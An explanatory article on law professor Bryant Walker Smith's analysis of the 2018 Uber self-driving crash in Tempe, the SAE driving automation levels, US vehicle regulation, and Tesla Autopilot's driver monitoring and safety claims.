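# Bryant Walker Smith on the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and on Tesla's Autopilot and "Full Self-Driving"

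## Who is Bryant Walker Smith, and what does a reader need to know to follow his arguments?

Bryant Walker Smith is an American law professor and engineer who has written about automated driving since 2012. Much of his public commentary concerns a fatal Uber crash and Tesla's driving systems. In March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle that Uber was developing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. Tesla's systems, sold as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", steer, brake and accelerate but still require a human to watch the road.

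*Bryant Walker Smith*, a biography from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), lists his main post as associate professor of law at the University of South Carolina, with a courtesy appointment in its engineering college. He is also an affiliate scholar at CIS, which hosts many of his posts on Uber and Tesla. He worked as a transportation engineer before he became a lawyer. Later he drafted a model law on automated driving for the Uniform Law Commission, a body that writes statutes for states to adopt, and vice-chaired a committee that advised the US Department of Transportation on new technologies.

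On February 4, 2026, Smith testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. He was the only one of the four witnesses who did not speak for the self-driving industry. The others, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing*, were a vice president of Tesla, the chief safety officer of the robotaxi company Waymo, and the head of the industry's trade association.

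The Stanford biography also credits him with coauthoring the "levels of driving automation", the scale that engineers and regulators use to sort driving features. That is accurate, though he was one of many authors. In *SAE Levels of Driving Automation*, a post from shortly before the scale first appeared in January 2014, Smith mentioned serving on the responsible committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, with experts from industry and government. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a later edition of the same standard, J3016, acknowledges that SAE largely adopted a set of German levels from 2013 and added a sixth. Smith had also contributed to the earlier thinking. His own list of works, *Publications*, includes a 2012 article on defining automated driving that he wrote with Tom Michael Gasser, the lead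 author of the German report on those levels.

In July 2025 Smith was an expert witness for the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in its case against Tesla, according to *Elon Musk's self-driving Tesla lies are finally catching up to him*, a press item on the Stanford CIS site. His views on Tesla call for some caution because this role makes him an interested party, although he had published his main criticisms of the company years earlier.

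### The SAE levels

The levels of driving automation differ in what the human still has to do. SAE International rejects reading them as a ranking of how clever a car is, and denies that level 4 is "better" than level 2.

| Level | SAE's name | What the human must do while the feature is on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Drive, perhaps with warnings or a moment of emergency braking |
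| 1 | Driver assistance | Drive and watch the road, with help on steering or speed |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Drive and watch the road, with help on steering and speed |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Stay ready to take over when the system asks |
| 4 | High driving automation | Nothing, within the conditions the maker designed the feature for |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Nothing, wherever a typical human driver could reasonably drive |

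The most important distinction for Smith's arguments is between level 2 and level 3. Systems up to level 2 are driver assistance systems, and those from level 3 up are automated driving systems. His plain-language guide, *Driving Automation Definitions*, gives one test for telling them apart: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public education campaign, applies the same test. At level 2 you are driving even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering, and from level 3 up you are not driving even if you are in the driver's seat.

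A level 2 feature might be holding a car in its lane on a freeway at 65 miles an hour when it fails to recognize a mattress ahead. The person in the driver's seat is watching the road and steers around it. The arrangement has worked, because level 2 features are designed to rely on that person to keep watching.

If the same person sleeps through the same trip, an onlooker would notice no difference for many miles, since the car still keeps its lane and speed. But the lack of supervision does not make the car an automated vehicle. The feature is still level 2 and the sleeper is still the driver. SAE International makes the same point about a driver who neglects the road while using cruise control. The car hits the mattress because the only person who could have spotted it is asleep.

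With a level 3 feature, the sleeper would also be failing at his job, since he has to be able to respond when the system prompts him to take over. He may sleep only at level 4, where the system has to deal with the mattress itself. If he does not wake up to take the exit at the end of the freeway, the system also has to bring the car to a safe stop.

An observer cannot tell which of these features is on by watching the car drive, and SAE International concedes that no set of tests can conclusively establish a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do. Smith's guide treats a developer's statement of the level, and of the roads and conditions it applies to, as a kind of promise to the public about what the feature can do. Much of his criticism of Tesla is about what the company has promised.

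### Functional level and aspirational level

A scale based on design intent gives a strange result for prototypes. Suppose a company is building a car that will one day need no driver. The company does not trust the car yet, so it pays a safety driver to watch the road and take over when something goes wrong. What level is the car?

Smith (2020), in *How Reporters Can Evaluate Automated Driving Announcements*, distinguishes between a system's aspirational level, which is what the developer hopes it can achieve, and its functional level, which is what the developer assumes it can achieve now. His example is the low-speed shuttle that many towns and airports have tried out. Its aspirational level is 4 because that is what its developer is aiming for. Its functional level is 2 because a human still has to pay attention throughout and step in, which is the human's job at level 2. Even the functional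 level reflects the developer's judgment of its own system, which can be wrong.

The standard recognizes only the first answer. SAE International calls it incorrect to label a level 4 design as level 2 just because a test driver has to supervise it on the road, and it does not allow a feature to have two levels at once. Smith accepts this as a reading of the standard and says the shuttle developers are correct to call their vehicles level 4. He adds the functional level because the official answer leaves out what anyone near the vehicle would most want to know, whether it can be trusted alone. He writes of a vehicle that requires an attentive safety driver: "Aspirational, yes. But actual, no." He compares it to air travel, where few passengers mind when the captain announces that the autopilot will be on, but they would mind if the captain added that he was getting off the plane.

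He suggests that reporters drop the level numbers and use plain descriptions. A driver assistance feature still requires a human to pay attention to the road. A vehicle under test is designed to drive itself but needs a safety driver until it can do so reliably. Only a vehicle that drives without a safety driver is level 4 both by design and in practice.

The two terms also explain why he discusses Uber and Tesla together. Testing an automated driving feature, he argues, is in many ways technically indistinguishable from using a driver assistance feature, because in both cases a human has to catch the machine's mistakes. But the law can treat the two very differently. California's statute defined "autonomous technology" as technology able to drive without human monitoring, and then required a human to monitor it during tests. Read literally, the testing rules would have covered no test vehicles.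 In December 2016, when Uber was testing in California without a permit, Smith argued in a post republished by Robohub as *Uber must follow California's laws* (2016) that the rules must cover "aspirationally automated driving". Under that reading, which the DMV shared, Uber needed permission to test, but Tesla did not need it to offer Autopilot. Five years later, Smith applied the same reasoning to Tesla in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2021).

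### Who regulates what

Authority over cars in the United States is split, and Smith's complaints make sense only if one knows which body could have acted.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards for new vehicles under a 1966 law. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply, and NHTSA does not approve them before sale. If it later suspects a defect, it can investigate and order a recall. A driving feature that no standard covers can therefore be sold without federal approval.

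The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, determines their probable causes and recommends changes. It cannot issue rules, order recalls or fine anyone, and NHTSA does not have to follow its recommendations.

States regulate drivers and cars in use by licensing people, registering and inspecting vehicles, and writing the traffic code. Some, like California, also issue permits for testing automated vehicles. California's DMV polices advertising too. In *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), it announced a ruling that two of Tesla's product names were misleading.

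The boundary between federal and state power over vehicles has never been clear. In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (2026), a letter to senators after the hearing, Smith explains that where a federal standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may keep its own standard only if it is identical. Under the same 1966 law, a manufacturer can be liable for an injury even if its product met every federal standard. Yet the Supreme Court has barred one crash victim from suing over a missing airbag, because the federal standard let manufacturers choose between airbags and automatic seat belts. It has allowed another to sue over a missing shoulder belt, although the standard offered manufacturers a choice there too.

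Automation makes this harder because the driver is now part of the vehicle that NHTSA regulates. After the Tempe crash, Smith said that combining a car and its driver "blurs the lines" between state and federal responsibilities (Stanford CIS, *Uber crash sparks talk of tighter rules for self-driving cars*). His Senate testimony, *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (2026), uses seat belts as an example. An ordinary car is not necessarily defective under federal law when its occupants are unbelted, but an automated driving system that sets off with unbelted passengers might be. A question for state troopers then becomes one for NHTSA, which Smith describes as a tiny agency with an already impossible mandate.

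He points out that states are the ones that can order an unsafe vehicle or driver off the road, and he does not conclude that the federal government should take over. When the House was considering a bill in early 2026 to limit state authority over automated vehicles, he sent the senators a dozen questions about what its language meant. One was whether a state could still require an automated driving company to hold the equivalent of a driver's license.

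### "Concerned" and "terrified"

For more than a decade, Smith has worried more about conventional driving than about automated driving. In a 2015 interview with *Popular Science*, which he quotes in his list of works, he said that when people ask whether he is concerned about self-driving cars, he answers, "Yes, but I'm terrified of today's cars." In February 2026 he told the Senate that we should be "concerned about automated driving but terrified about conventional driving."

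The terror is based on road-death statistics. About 100 people die on American roads every day, or some 36,500 a year. He testified that American driving is twice as dangerous per mile as Canadian or Australian driving. He lives in South Carolina, and he put his own risk of dying in a crash at ten times that of his friends in the United Kingdom, though that risk depends on how much people drive as well as how safely.

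Because of these figures, he does not panic over a single crash. After Herzberg's death he noted that the United States averages about one traffic death per 100 million miles. In a comment quoted in Stanford CIS's *Uber's transparency is key to making self-driving cars safer*, he said the Uber crash was "not statistically determinative" but came "uncomfortably soon". He was right on both counts. A test fleet exactly as safe as ordinary traffic would have a little under a one in ten chance of killing someone in its first ten million miles. An early death is therefore evidence against the technology, but far from proof that it is worse than human drivers. He answered "Absolutely not" when asked whether he would advise a community to ban automated vehicles.

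Smith is just as critical of the promise that automated driving will fix road safety. Canada and Australia did not get their safer roads from robotaxis. In *Opening Statement of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (2026), the spoken version of his testimony, he remarked that he could not yet hail a robotaxi in London, but he could cross the street. In his view, people are dying because the United States is careless about road safety in general, not because it is careful about automated driving. He is answering the familiar argument for moving quickly, that every month of caution leads to more deaths. His answer is only partial, because it shows that a country can cut deaths without automation but not that automation would save few lives in a country that refuses to take other measures. Smith does not claim otherwise, and says automated driving "could help".

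His second objection is that believing automated driving will be a panacea "virtually guarantees it won't be", as he told the senators, because that belief blinds developers to risks they do not expect and may even create. He reminded them that people once welcomed the car as the clean alternative to the horse. A car emits about 25 pounds of carbon dioxide a day, about the same weight as the manure a horse produces.

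A new automated driving system has no record to judge it by. Proving directly that it is safe takes millions of miles on real roads, so somebody has to decide whether to allow that driving before the proof exists. Smith would instead judge the company, by asking whether it has earned trust.

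## What did he say went wrong in Tempe, and whom did he hold responsible?

Smith wrote that the crash "will test whether Uber is becoming a trustworthy company" in *Uber's Fatal Crash*, a post that Robohub republished on March 21, 2018, three days after Herzberg's death. At the time, nobody outside the investigation knew why the car had not stopped. The NTSB published the full explanation twenty months later in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

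### The last six seconds

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was alone in a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. The car was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route, doing about 44 miles an hour where the limit was 45. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet. That was early enough to stop, but the software never correctly predicted her path. It based each prediction on an object's past positions and on a "goal" that depended on what kind of object it was. The software treated a vehicle or bicycle in a lane as likely to continue along that lane, and an unknown object as stationary. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded that object's past positions.

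| Seconds before impact | What the software took Herzberg for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the lane beside the car's |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car's |
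| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it had no goal for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had not built the software to expect such people, even though it trained its safety drivers to expect them and the drivers told investigators that they met them routinely.

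At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so it had programmed a one-second pause, called "action suppression", during which the software withheld braking while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. The software did not alert the safety driver when the pause began.

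When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, braking within Uber's limit still could not prevent the collision. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if that would only make a collision less severe, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

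The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its system was driving. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with the factory braking on. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Those simulations assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a dummy, and that car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

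Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She spent about a third of her driving time looking down toward where she had put it, including five of the last six seconds. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the tablet on which safety drivers noted unusual events, but its data showed no activity at that time. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

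The NTSB, which does not assign blame, named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of safety drivers and lack of any remedy for "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that seldom fails, as contributing causes. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department.

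The details about Uber are still damning. It cut the crew of each test car from two people to one in the fall of 2017, which let it put more cars on the road. It had cameras pointed at its safety drivers but seldom looked at the footage. When it did, it found that 18 of them had broken its ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. The self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

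### What Smith said as the facts came out

When Smith wrote his first post, the public knew little more than that the car had been driving itself, with a safety driver at the wheel, and that the victim had been crossing the street. He asked whether the automated driving system and the safety driver had recognized her, predicted her path and responded appropriately. The NTSB later found a failure at each of these steps.

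Smith evaluated the vehicle and the human together, as a "testing system (which includes both vehicle and driver)", so he considered the lawfulness of Herzberg's crossing "only marginally relevant" to how well that system had performed. This was a sound judgment, because people cross mid-block every day and a test program should be able to cope with them. The NTSB also concluded that Uber should have anticipated such crossings in a city, though it counted Herzberg's among the causes of the crash. Smith wrote that a single death showed little statistically but was not reassuring either.

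On March 21 the Tempe police released a 22-second video that showed Herzberg emerging from darkness just ahead of the car and Vasquez looking down. Smith's first impression was "outrage", according to Stanford CIS's *Arizona police release video of fatal collision with Uber self-driving SUV*. He said the video was not the full picture but "strongly suggests" a failure by the automated driving system and a lack of due care by both the safety driver and the victim. His remark about the victim does not contradict his post, because whether Herzberg took care affects how responsibility is divided but has little bearing on how to judge Uber's equipment.

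The video made the road look darker than it was. NTSB investigators who visited the site at night could see much farther than the video showed, and a police officer approaching slowly in the same car could make out a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet. Smith's criticism of the system did not depend on how well lit the road was, because radar and laser sensors work in the dark.

He also estimated how far the car had traveled while nobody was watching. In Stanford CIS's *The role of humans in self-driving cars is even more complicated*, he said that Vasquez seemed to look down twice for nearly five seconds, and that a car going 37 miles an hour covers about 250 feet in that time. Both the speed and the distance were too low. Five seconds at 37 miles an hour is about 270 feet, and at the speed the NTSB later established it is more than 320 feet, nearly the distance at which the radar first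 detected Herzberg.

The NTSB's preliminary report of May 24, 2018, revealed that the software had identified an emergency but had not warned Vasquez, to whom Uber had left the emergency braking. "That seems like a serious design omission," Smith said in Stanford CIS's *Uber Self-Driving Car in Crash Wasn't Programmed to Brake*. He added that he could understand disabling Volvo's systems, but that it sounded as if Uber had given a lot of tasks to a single safety driver.

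The final report supports him on the braking and the workload. He was too generous about Uber's decision to switch off the Volvo systems. Uber had a technical reason, but it did not replace all their functions. By December 2018 it had resolved the conflict between its own systems and Volvo's by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which braking command would take priority.

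In November 2018 Uber published a safety report. In Stanford CIS's *Uber report looks to rebuild goodwill with regulators*, Smith blamed the death on tests Uber had run in circumstances that seemed to him "irresponsible at best". He called Uber's report a good start and said Uber in particular should go further.

He gave his most complete explanation in 2020, after prosecutors had charged Vasquez. He told Streetsblog, for its article *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death*, that the crash resulted from a "vicious cycle" in which the driver wrongly assumed that the software would be vigilant and its designers wrongly assumed that the driver would be.

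The designers evidently relied on the driver, since the one-second pause made sense only if somebody was watching the road. That Vasquez relied on the car is an inference about what she was thinking. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and research on complacency suggests that people watch a machine less closely the more reliable it seems. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of such complacency, but it also called one 26-second look away from the road, earlier in the same trip, deliberate. The evidence does not show whether she stopped watching the road because she trusted the car or because she preferred to watch television.

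### Arizona's welcome

Smith wrote in his first post that the crash had "a long prologue that does not look good". In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars in a dispute over permits, and Uber trucked them to Arizona. According to the Boston public broadcaster GBH, Governor Doug Ducey tweeted that California's action was what "OVER-regulation looks like" and welcomed the cars "with open arms and wide open roads". The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) listed "no special permits or licensing" among the state's attractions.

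Smith saw a wider contest behind this, saying that month in Stanford CIS's *Uber sends self-driving cars to Arizona after failed San Francisco pilot* that every state wanted to be "the Silicon Valley of automated driving". In his post, he objected that a company had refused to comply with one state's law and that the governor of another had cheered. He did not think that testing without a special statute was improper in itself, and in another interview, excerpted by Stanford CIS, he pointed out that many early tests in California had come before that state's law.

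Arizona's rules at the time came from executive orders. The first, from 2015, required only that somebody inside or outside a car with an automated driving system could direct its movement if necessary. The second took effect on March 1, 2018, seventeen days before the crash. It required companies to file a statement of compliance if they tested with nobody on board, but the state had no process for checking the statements. Uber did not have to file one because it had a safety driver in the car.

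On March 26 Ducey suspended Uber's testing. According to the Phoenix radio station KJZZ (2018), his letter cited an "unquestionable failure" to meet the state's safety expectations, and he tweeted that for him it had been about public safety from the beginning. Uber had already stopped testing on its own, but a spokesman for the governor told the public broadcaster AZPM that the order would keep the company barred in Arizona even if it resumed elsewhere. Fifteen months earlier, Ducey had mocked California for stopping Uber's cars. Smith wrote a second post, which *Publications* lists as "A Sad Irony for Governor Ducy after Uber's Fatal Crash".

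The NTSB wanted Arizona to require every developer to submit an application that included a plan for dealing with inattentive safety drivers, and to have experts review the application before granting a permit. It criticized the state for doing nothing like this since the crash. In a 2019 article, *The Wild, Wild West*, law student DeArman similarly called for the legislature to create a task force with power to regulate the industry.

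Would a permit have saved Herzberg? I doubt that the paperwork alone would have.

By March 2018 Uber was also testing in San Francisco, so California's permit requirement had not screened it out. Uber officially banned phone use and had cameras to enforce the ban. A reviewer of a permit application would have found the problem only by asking how often anyone watched the footage.

### The company as driver

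In his slides for *The Trustworthy Automated Driving Company*, Smith (2019) asks who the "driver" of an automated vehicle is and answers, "Companies drive automated vehicles." In his 2026 testimony, he explained that a company does this through a combination of machine agents (the hardware and software) and human agents, including the remote assistants who help a robotaxi when it gets stuck. By the same logic, a safety driver is also a human agent of the company.

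On this view, Uber was the only driver of the car in Tempe, and both of its agents, the software and Vasquez, failed. Uber wrote the software that relied on Vasquez, put her in the car alone, and chose not to check on her. The "vicious cycle" was therefore a fault in Uber's design, whatever Vasquez herself did wrong.

Smith (2019) also presented a legal version of the idea in slides for a talk in Ottawa. In it, a company called an "automated driving provider" identifies itself to the state and vouches that its vehicle can obey the traffic code. The provider is the legal driver from the start of automated operation until a human driver intentionally ends it. That last condition could be awkward to apply in Tempe, where Vasquez's turn of the wheel disengaged the system 0.02 seconds before impact. A literal reading might make her the driver at the moment of the collision, even though the events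 that led to it had already happened.

Arizona officials accepted part of this reasoning for cars with nobody inside. They told Phoenix New Times that if a fully autonomous test vehicle negligently killed someone, the company operating it could be criminally liable, just as a person could. But the Uber car had a human, Vasquez, in the driver's seat. In 2019 prosecutors found "no basis" for criminal liability on Uber's part, and in 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offense of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

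Smith told Streetsblog that the charge against Vasquez "does not vindicate Uber in any way". He argued that companies drive these vehicles "conceptually and morally, even if not legally", and that criminal law reaches an individual "bad actor" more easily than it reaches corporate decisions. He added that Uber's testing program had made this kind of distraction foreseeable. The 18 phone violations support this, since they gave Uber evidence of the danger. But a foreseeable danger is not enough to prove a crime, and Uber's written rules prohibited what Vasquez did. Her guilt would also be consistent with Smith's argument, and he had faulted her lack of care as soon as he saw the video.

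A civil trial might have tested the theory better. Soon after the crash, in Stanford CIS's *'Uber should be shut down'*, Smith said that Herzberg's family could argue that the car maker, the safety driver, the suppliers of particular technologies and Uber itself were all liable. In the same article Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, predicted that Uber would settle immediately for an undisclosed sum. Uber did settle with Herzberg's husband and daughter, so no jury had to decide what it owed the people on the roads where it tested. They later sued the city of Tempe for $10 million over a brick path on the median that looked like a place to cross.

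### Judging a company before it crashes

Smith's second conclusion is about how to judge a new system before anyone is hurt, when it has no record. He told the Senate that the best proxy for the safety of automated vehicles is the trustworthiness of the companies behind them.

In 2026, Smith gave three tests for whether a company is trustworthy. First, it shares its safety philosophy by explaining what it does, why it thinks that is reasonably safe, and why the public can believe it. Second, it promises to market only what it believes is safe, to be candid about its limits and failures, and to make things right when it fails. Third, it keeps that promise by managing public expectations, supervising the product throughout its life, and mitigating harms "promptly, fully, and publicly". Smith considers it a betrayal of trust to force victims into arbitration or buy their silence.

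Applying these tests to Uber is fair because Smith's March 2018 post already contained the first and much of the second. Uber did badly on them before the crash. NHTSA had been inviting developers to submit safety self-assessments since 2017, but Uber did not submit its first until November 2018, more than seven months after Herzberg's death. Uber also supervised its safety drivers poorly, even by its own rules.

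Uber did better after the crash. It stopped testing the next day, gave the NTSB extensive data and commissioned an outside review. It resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December at no more than 25 miles an hour, with two people in each car and a camera system that alerted supervisors when the driver looked away. The NTSB judged that these changes began to address the failings. The settlement is harder to judge. It was prompt but not public, and because the amount was undisclosed, the public cannot tell whether it was full.

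A proxy is useful only if it works before a crash, and Uber is a difficult case. Its defiance of California was public, and Smith would have counted it against the company. But its crash record looked harmless. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's. The worst evidence, such as the unwatched footage and the suppressed braking, was visible only inside the company.

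In Stanford CIS's *The Bold Robocar Roaming Las Vegas Without a Human Backup*, Smith described the "traditional wisdom" that large companies would act responsibly because an accident would hurt their whole business, and said he wanted more from them than a superficial "trust us". In his written answers to senators, he said a company's data must be available and verifiable, and must record failures as well as successes. He gave the example of the robotaxi company Cruise, which quickly showed regulators a video of a human driver hitting a pedestrian in a 2023 crash. Cruise did not show or mention that its own robotaxi had then dragged her about 20 feet, so it would have looked candid to anyone without the rest of the footage.

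Smaller failures, in which no person dies, can also be used to judge developers. After the Cruise crash, Smith assumed that every developer would make sure its cars could detect what was underneath them. Waymo's cars later killed a cat and then a dog, in circumstances that he said suggested he was wrong. In December 2025, Waymo's cars added to gridlock in San Francisco when a power outage knocked out traffic signals. Smith gave the company credit for explaining the failure publicly, but the federal advisory committee he vice-chaired had warned of that kind of failure a year earlier. His tests don't include a way to add up such evidence. For example, he does not say how much a company's candor after a failure makes up for its lack of imagination beforehand.

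The NTSB's proposal was more limited and easier to carry out. It asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments and evaluate them, including each company's plan for monitoring its safety drivers. At the time, 16 developers had submitted voluntary reports, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. An evaluator who asked for Uber's camera reviews in February 2018 would have found that supervisors rarely did any. Such an inspection can show how a company supervises its tests, but it is less useful for judging integrity, because a company willing to withhold a video from regulators could also withhold its records from an inspector.

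## What did he want Tesla and NHTSA to do about inattentive drivers?

Five days after Herzberg's death, a Tesla driver died in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot engaged. Uber could train its safety drivers or put a colleague beside them, but the Tesla driver was a customer, so Tesla could only design the car around what a customer was likely to do.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, Autopilot steered the southbound Model X into the paved wedge between US Highway 101 and an exit ramp on the morning of March 23, 2018. The car hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 miles an hour. A crash attenuator, a cushion meant to absorb part of the impact, was still wrecked from an earlier collision. The driver was probably distracted by a game on his phone.

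Tesla blamed the driver and the attenuator, and praised Autopilot. It argued that moral and legal liability both depend on "a broken promise, and there was none here." Smith summed up the company's position that April in *Tesla's Fatal Crash*: the driver knew he should pay attention, he did not, and he died.

### Why a warning is not enough

Smith objected that this reasoning is too broad. It would also excuse a company that sold an outrageously dangerous car with a label saying so. It would seem to apply even if the driver had hit a pedestrian, who had agreed to nothing.

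Smith's main point was that driver inattention is "foreseeable (and foreseen)". The NTSB had already found that the Tesla driver in an earlier fatal crash, in Florida, was inattentive. A company that knows its customers will look away has to ask what it could reasonably do about that. He traced this idea to Ralph Nader, whose argument that crashes are foreseeable and could be survivable led Congress to establish NHTSA.

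He compared Autopilot to early airbags, which manufacturers designed around men of average size. Those airbags saved lives but endangered children and lighter adults. Responsible companies designed a second generation that was safer for everyone, rather than defending the first as safer than no airbag. In the same way, Autopilot could be a net benefit and Tesla could still owe its customers a better version.

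Smith agreed with Tesla that the only promise made for a level 2 system is that it works until it doesn't, and that driver responsibility is critical. Unlike Tesla, he concluded that the company should work harder to keep drivers engaged, because the car's safety still depends on an imperfect human.

### Three remedies, and what became of them

First, he proposed better detection of inattentive drivers. Tesla judged attention by the torque, or turning force, that a driver's hands put on the steering wheel, but a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone. General Motors' level 2 system, Super Cruise, tracked the position of the driver's head.

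He also wanted Tesla to separate safety features from convenience features, and to make the convenience features depend more strictly on the driver's attention. Lane keeping that acts only near the edge of the lane can save a distracted driver, but the car may "ping pong" between the lines, so few people would want to relax while using it. Lane centering gives a smooth ride and makes it easier to look away. Likewise, a car can slow down automatically without also speeding up automatically. A driver who stopped watching the road would lose lane centering and automatic acceleration but keep lane keeping and automatic slowing.

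Finally, he suggested that Tesla could alert the police when a driver was behaving dangerously. He did not say how dangerous the behavior would have to be. In 2026 Smith warned senators that governments can get information from companies without the warrant they would otherwise need. Tesla reporting its drivers to the police would raise a similar concern.

The NTSB agreed with him about detection. In February 2020 it found that the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver had contributed to the Mountain View crash, and The Drive reported that the board called wheel torque a "poor surrogate" for attention. In 2017 the board had asked six manufacturers for better monitoring and tighter limits on where their systems could be used. Tesla was the only one that did not reply. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had dismissed eye tracking as "ineffective" in 2018.

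The NTSB also wanted NHTSA to investigate Autopilot and to require driver monitoring that met a standard. NHTSA (2020) replied in June that it had not found that a defect investigation was warranted, and that it was still researching monitoring. It resisted another request, to verify that manufacturers limit their systems to suitable conditions, calling it "potentially impractical". It had a legitimate difficulty, because federal standards must be objective and these systems vary widely and change with software updates. But in its letter NHTSA repeatedly relied on the premise that a level 2 driver must be fully attentive, which was also the starting premise of Tesla's defense.

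NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 and ended it close to Smith's position. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of these 211 crashes, investigators could determine how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It was at least five seconds in 59 crashes and at least ten in 19.

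The drivers in these crashes had satisfied Tesla's checks for engagement, which strongly supports Smith's first proposal. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak monitoring with a system that drivers could use so freely. The review does not show whether Autopilot caused more crashes than it prevented. Tesla does not learn of every crash, so the crash rate with Autopilot on is uncertain.

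In 111 crashes, the driver seems to have switched off automatic steering by accident while cruise control stayed on. This complicates Smith's second proposal, because a car that turns off some of its assistance has to make clear to the driver what is still on. His proposal would at least have turned off automatic acceleration too, rather than leave the car holding its speed with nobody steering.

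In December 2023 Tesla recalled every car it had built with Autopilot, about two million, and sent them a software update with more controls and alerts. The update also suspended Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention, according to Teslarati. The suspension, which did not involve the police, resembles Smith's idea of making convenience conditional on attention, but it punishes repeated inattention, whereas he wanted to require attention at the time.

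NHTSA soon doubted that the update was enough. In April 2024 it opened a new inquiry, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), after identifying 20 crashes of cars that had received the update. Part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and the driver could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported that when NHTSA tested updated cars with the camera obscured, it found no difference in when the warnings began.

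### Did Autopilot cut crashes by 40 percent?

Tesla answered all such criticism by saying that the government had found its system to reduce crashes by as much as 40 percent. The figure came from NHTSA, which had reported in January 2017, without publishing the data, that crashes fell from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles after Tesla installed Autosteer.

Smith pointed out that these were only crashes in which an airbag deployed, a qualification that NHTSA mentioned once and Tesla left out. He then tested the figure with arithmetic he called "crude reverse engineering".

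The two rates covered all the miles these cars drove, whether or not Autopilot was on. Suppose it was on for half of them, and the other half stayed as dangerous as before. To bring the average down to 0.8, the rate with Autopilot on would have to be 0.3:

0.5 × 1.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.8

That is a cut of 77 percent, or 80 percent using Tesla's rounded figure of 40 percent. But in Pennsylvania about 20 percent of vehicles in reported crashes are struck from behind, and Autopilot can rarely prevent that. Twenty percent of 1.3 is 0.26, which is nearly all of the 0.3, so Autopilot would have had to prevent essentially every other kind of crash.

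The result depends heavily on the guess about how much Autopilot was used. If it was on for 80 percent of the miles, it would need to prevent only about half of crashes. The 20 percent figure is also probably too high for this purpose, since a car hit from behind is less likely to deploy its airbags. The check made the claim look implausible but didn't disprove it.

Smith also compared Tesla's rate with that of other cars. Pennsylvania had about two reported crashed vehicles per million miles. If half of them deployed an airbag, the ordinary rate would be about one per million miles, close to Tesla's 0.8. Half may be too high, which would make the comparison too favorable to Tesla. NHTSA later found that only 18 percent of police-reported crashes nationally involved an airbag deployment, but that share is not strictly comparable because Pennsylvania's reported crashes tend to be serious.

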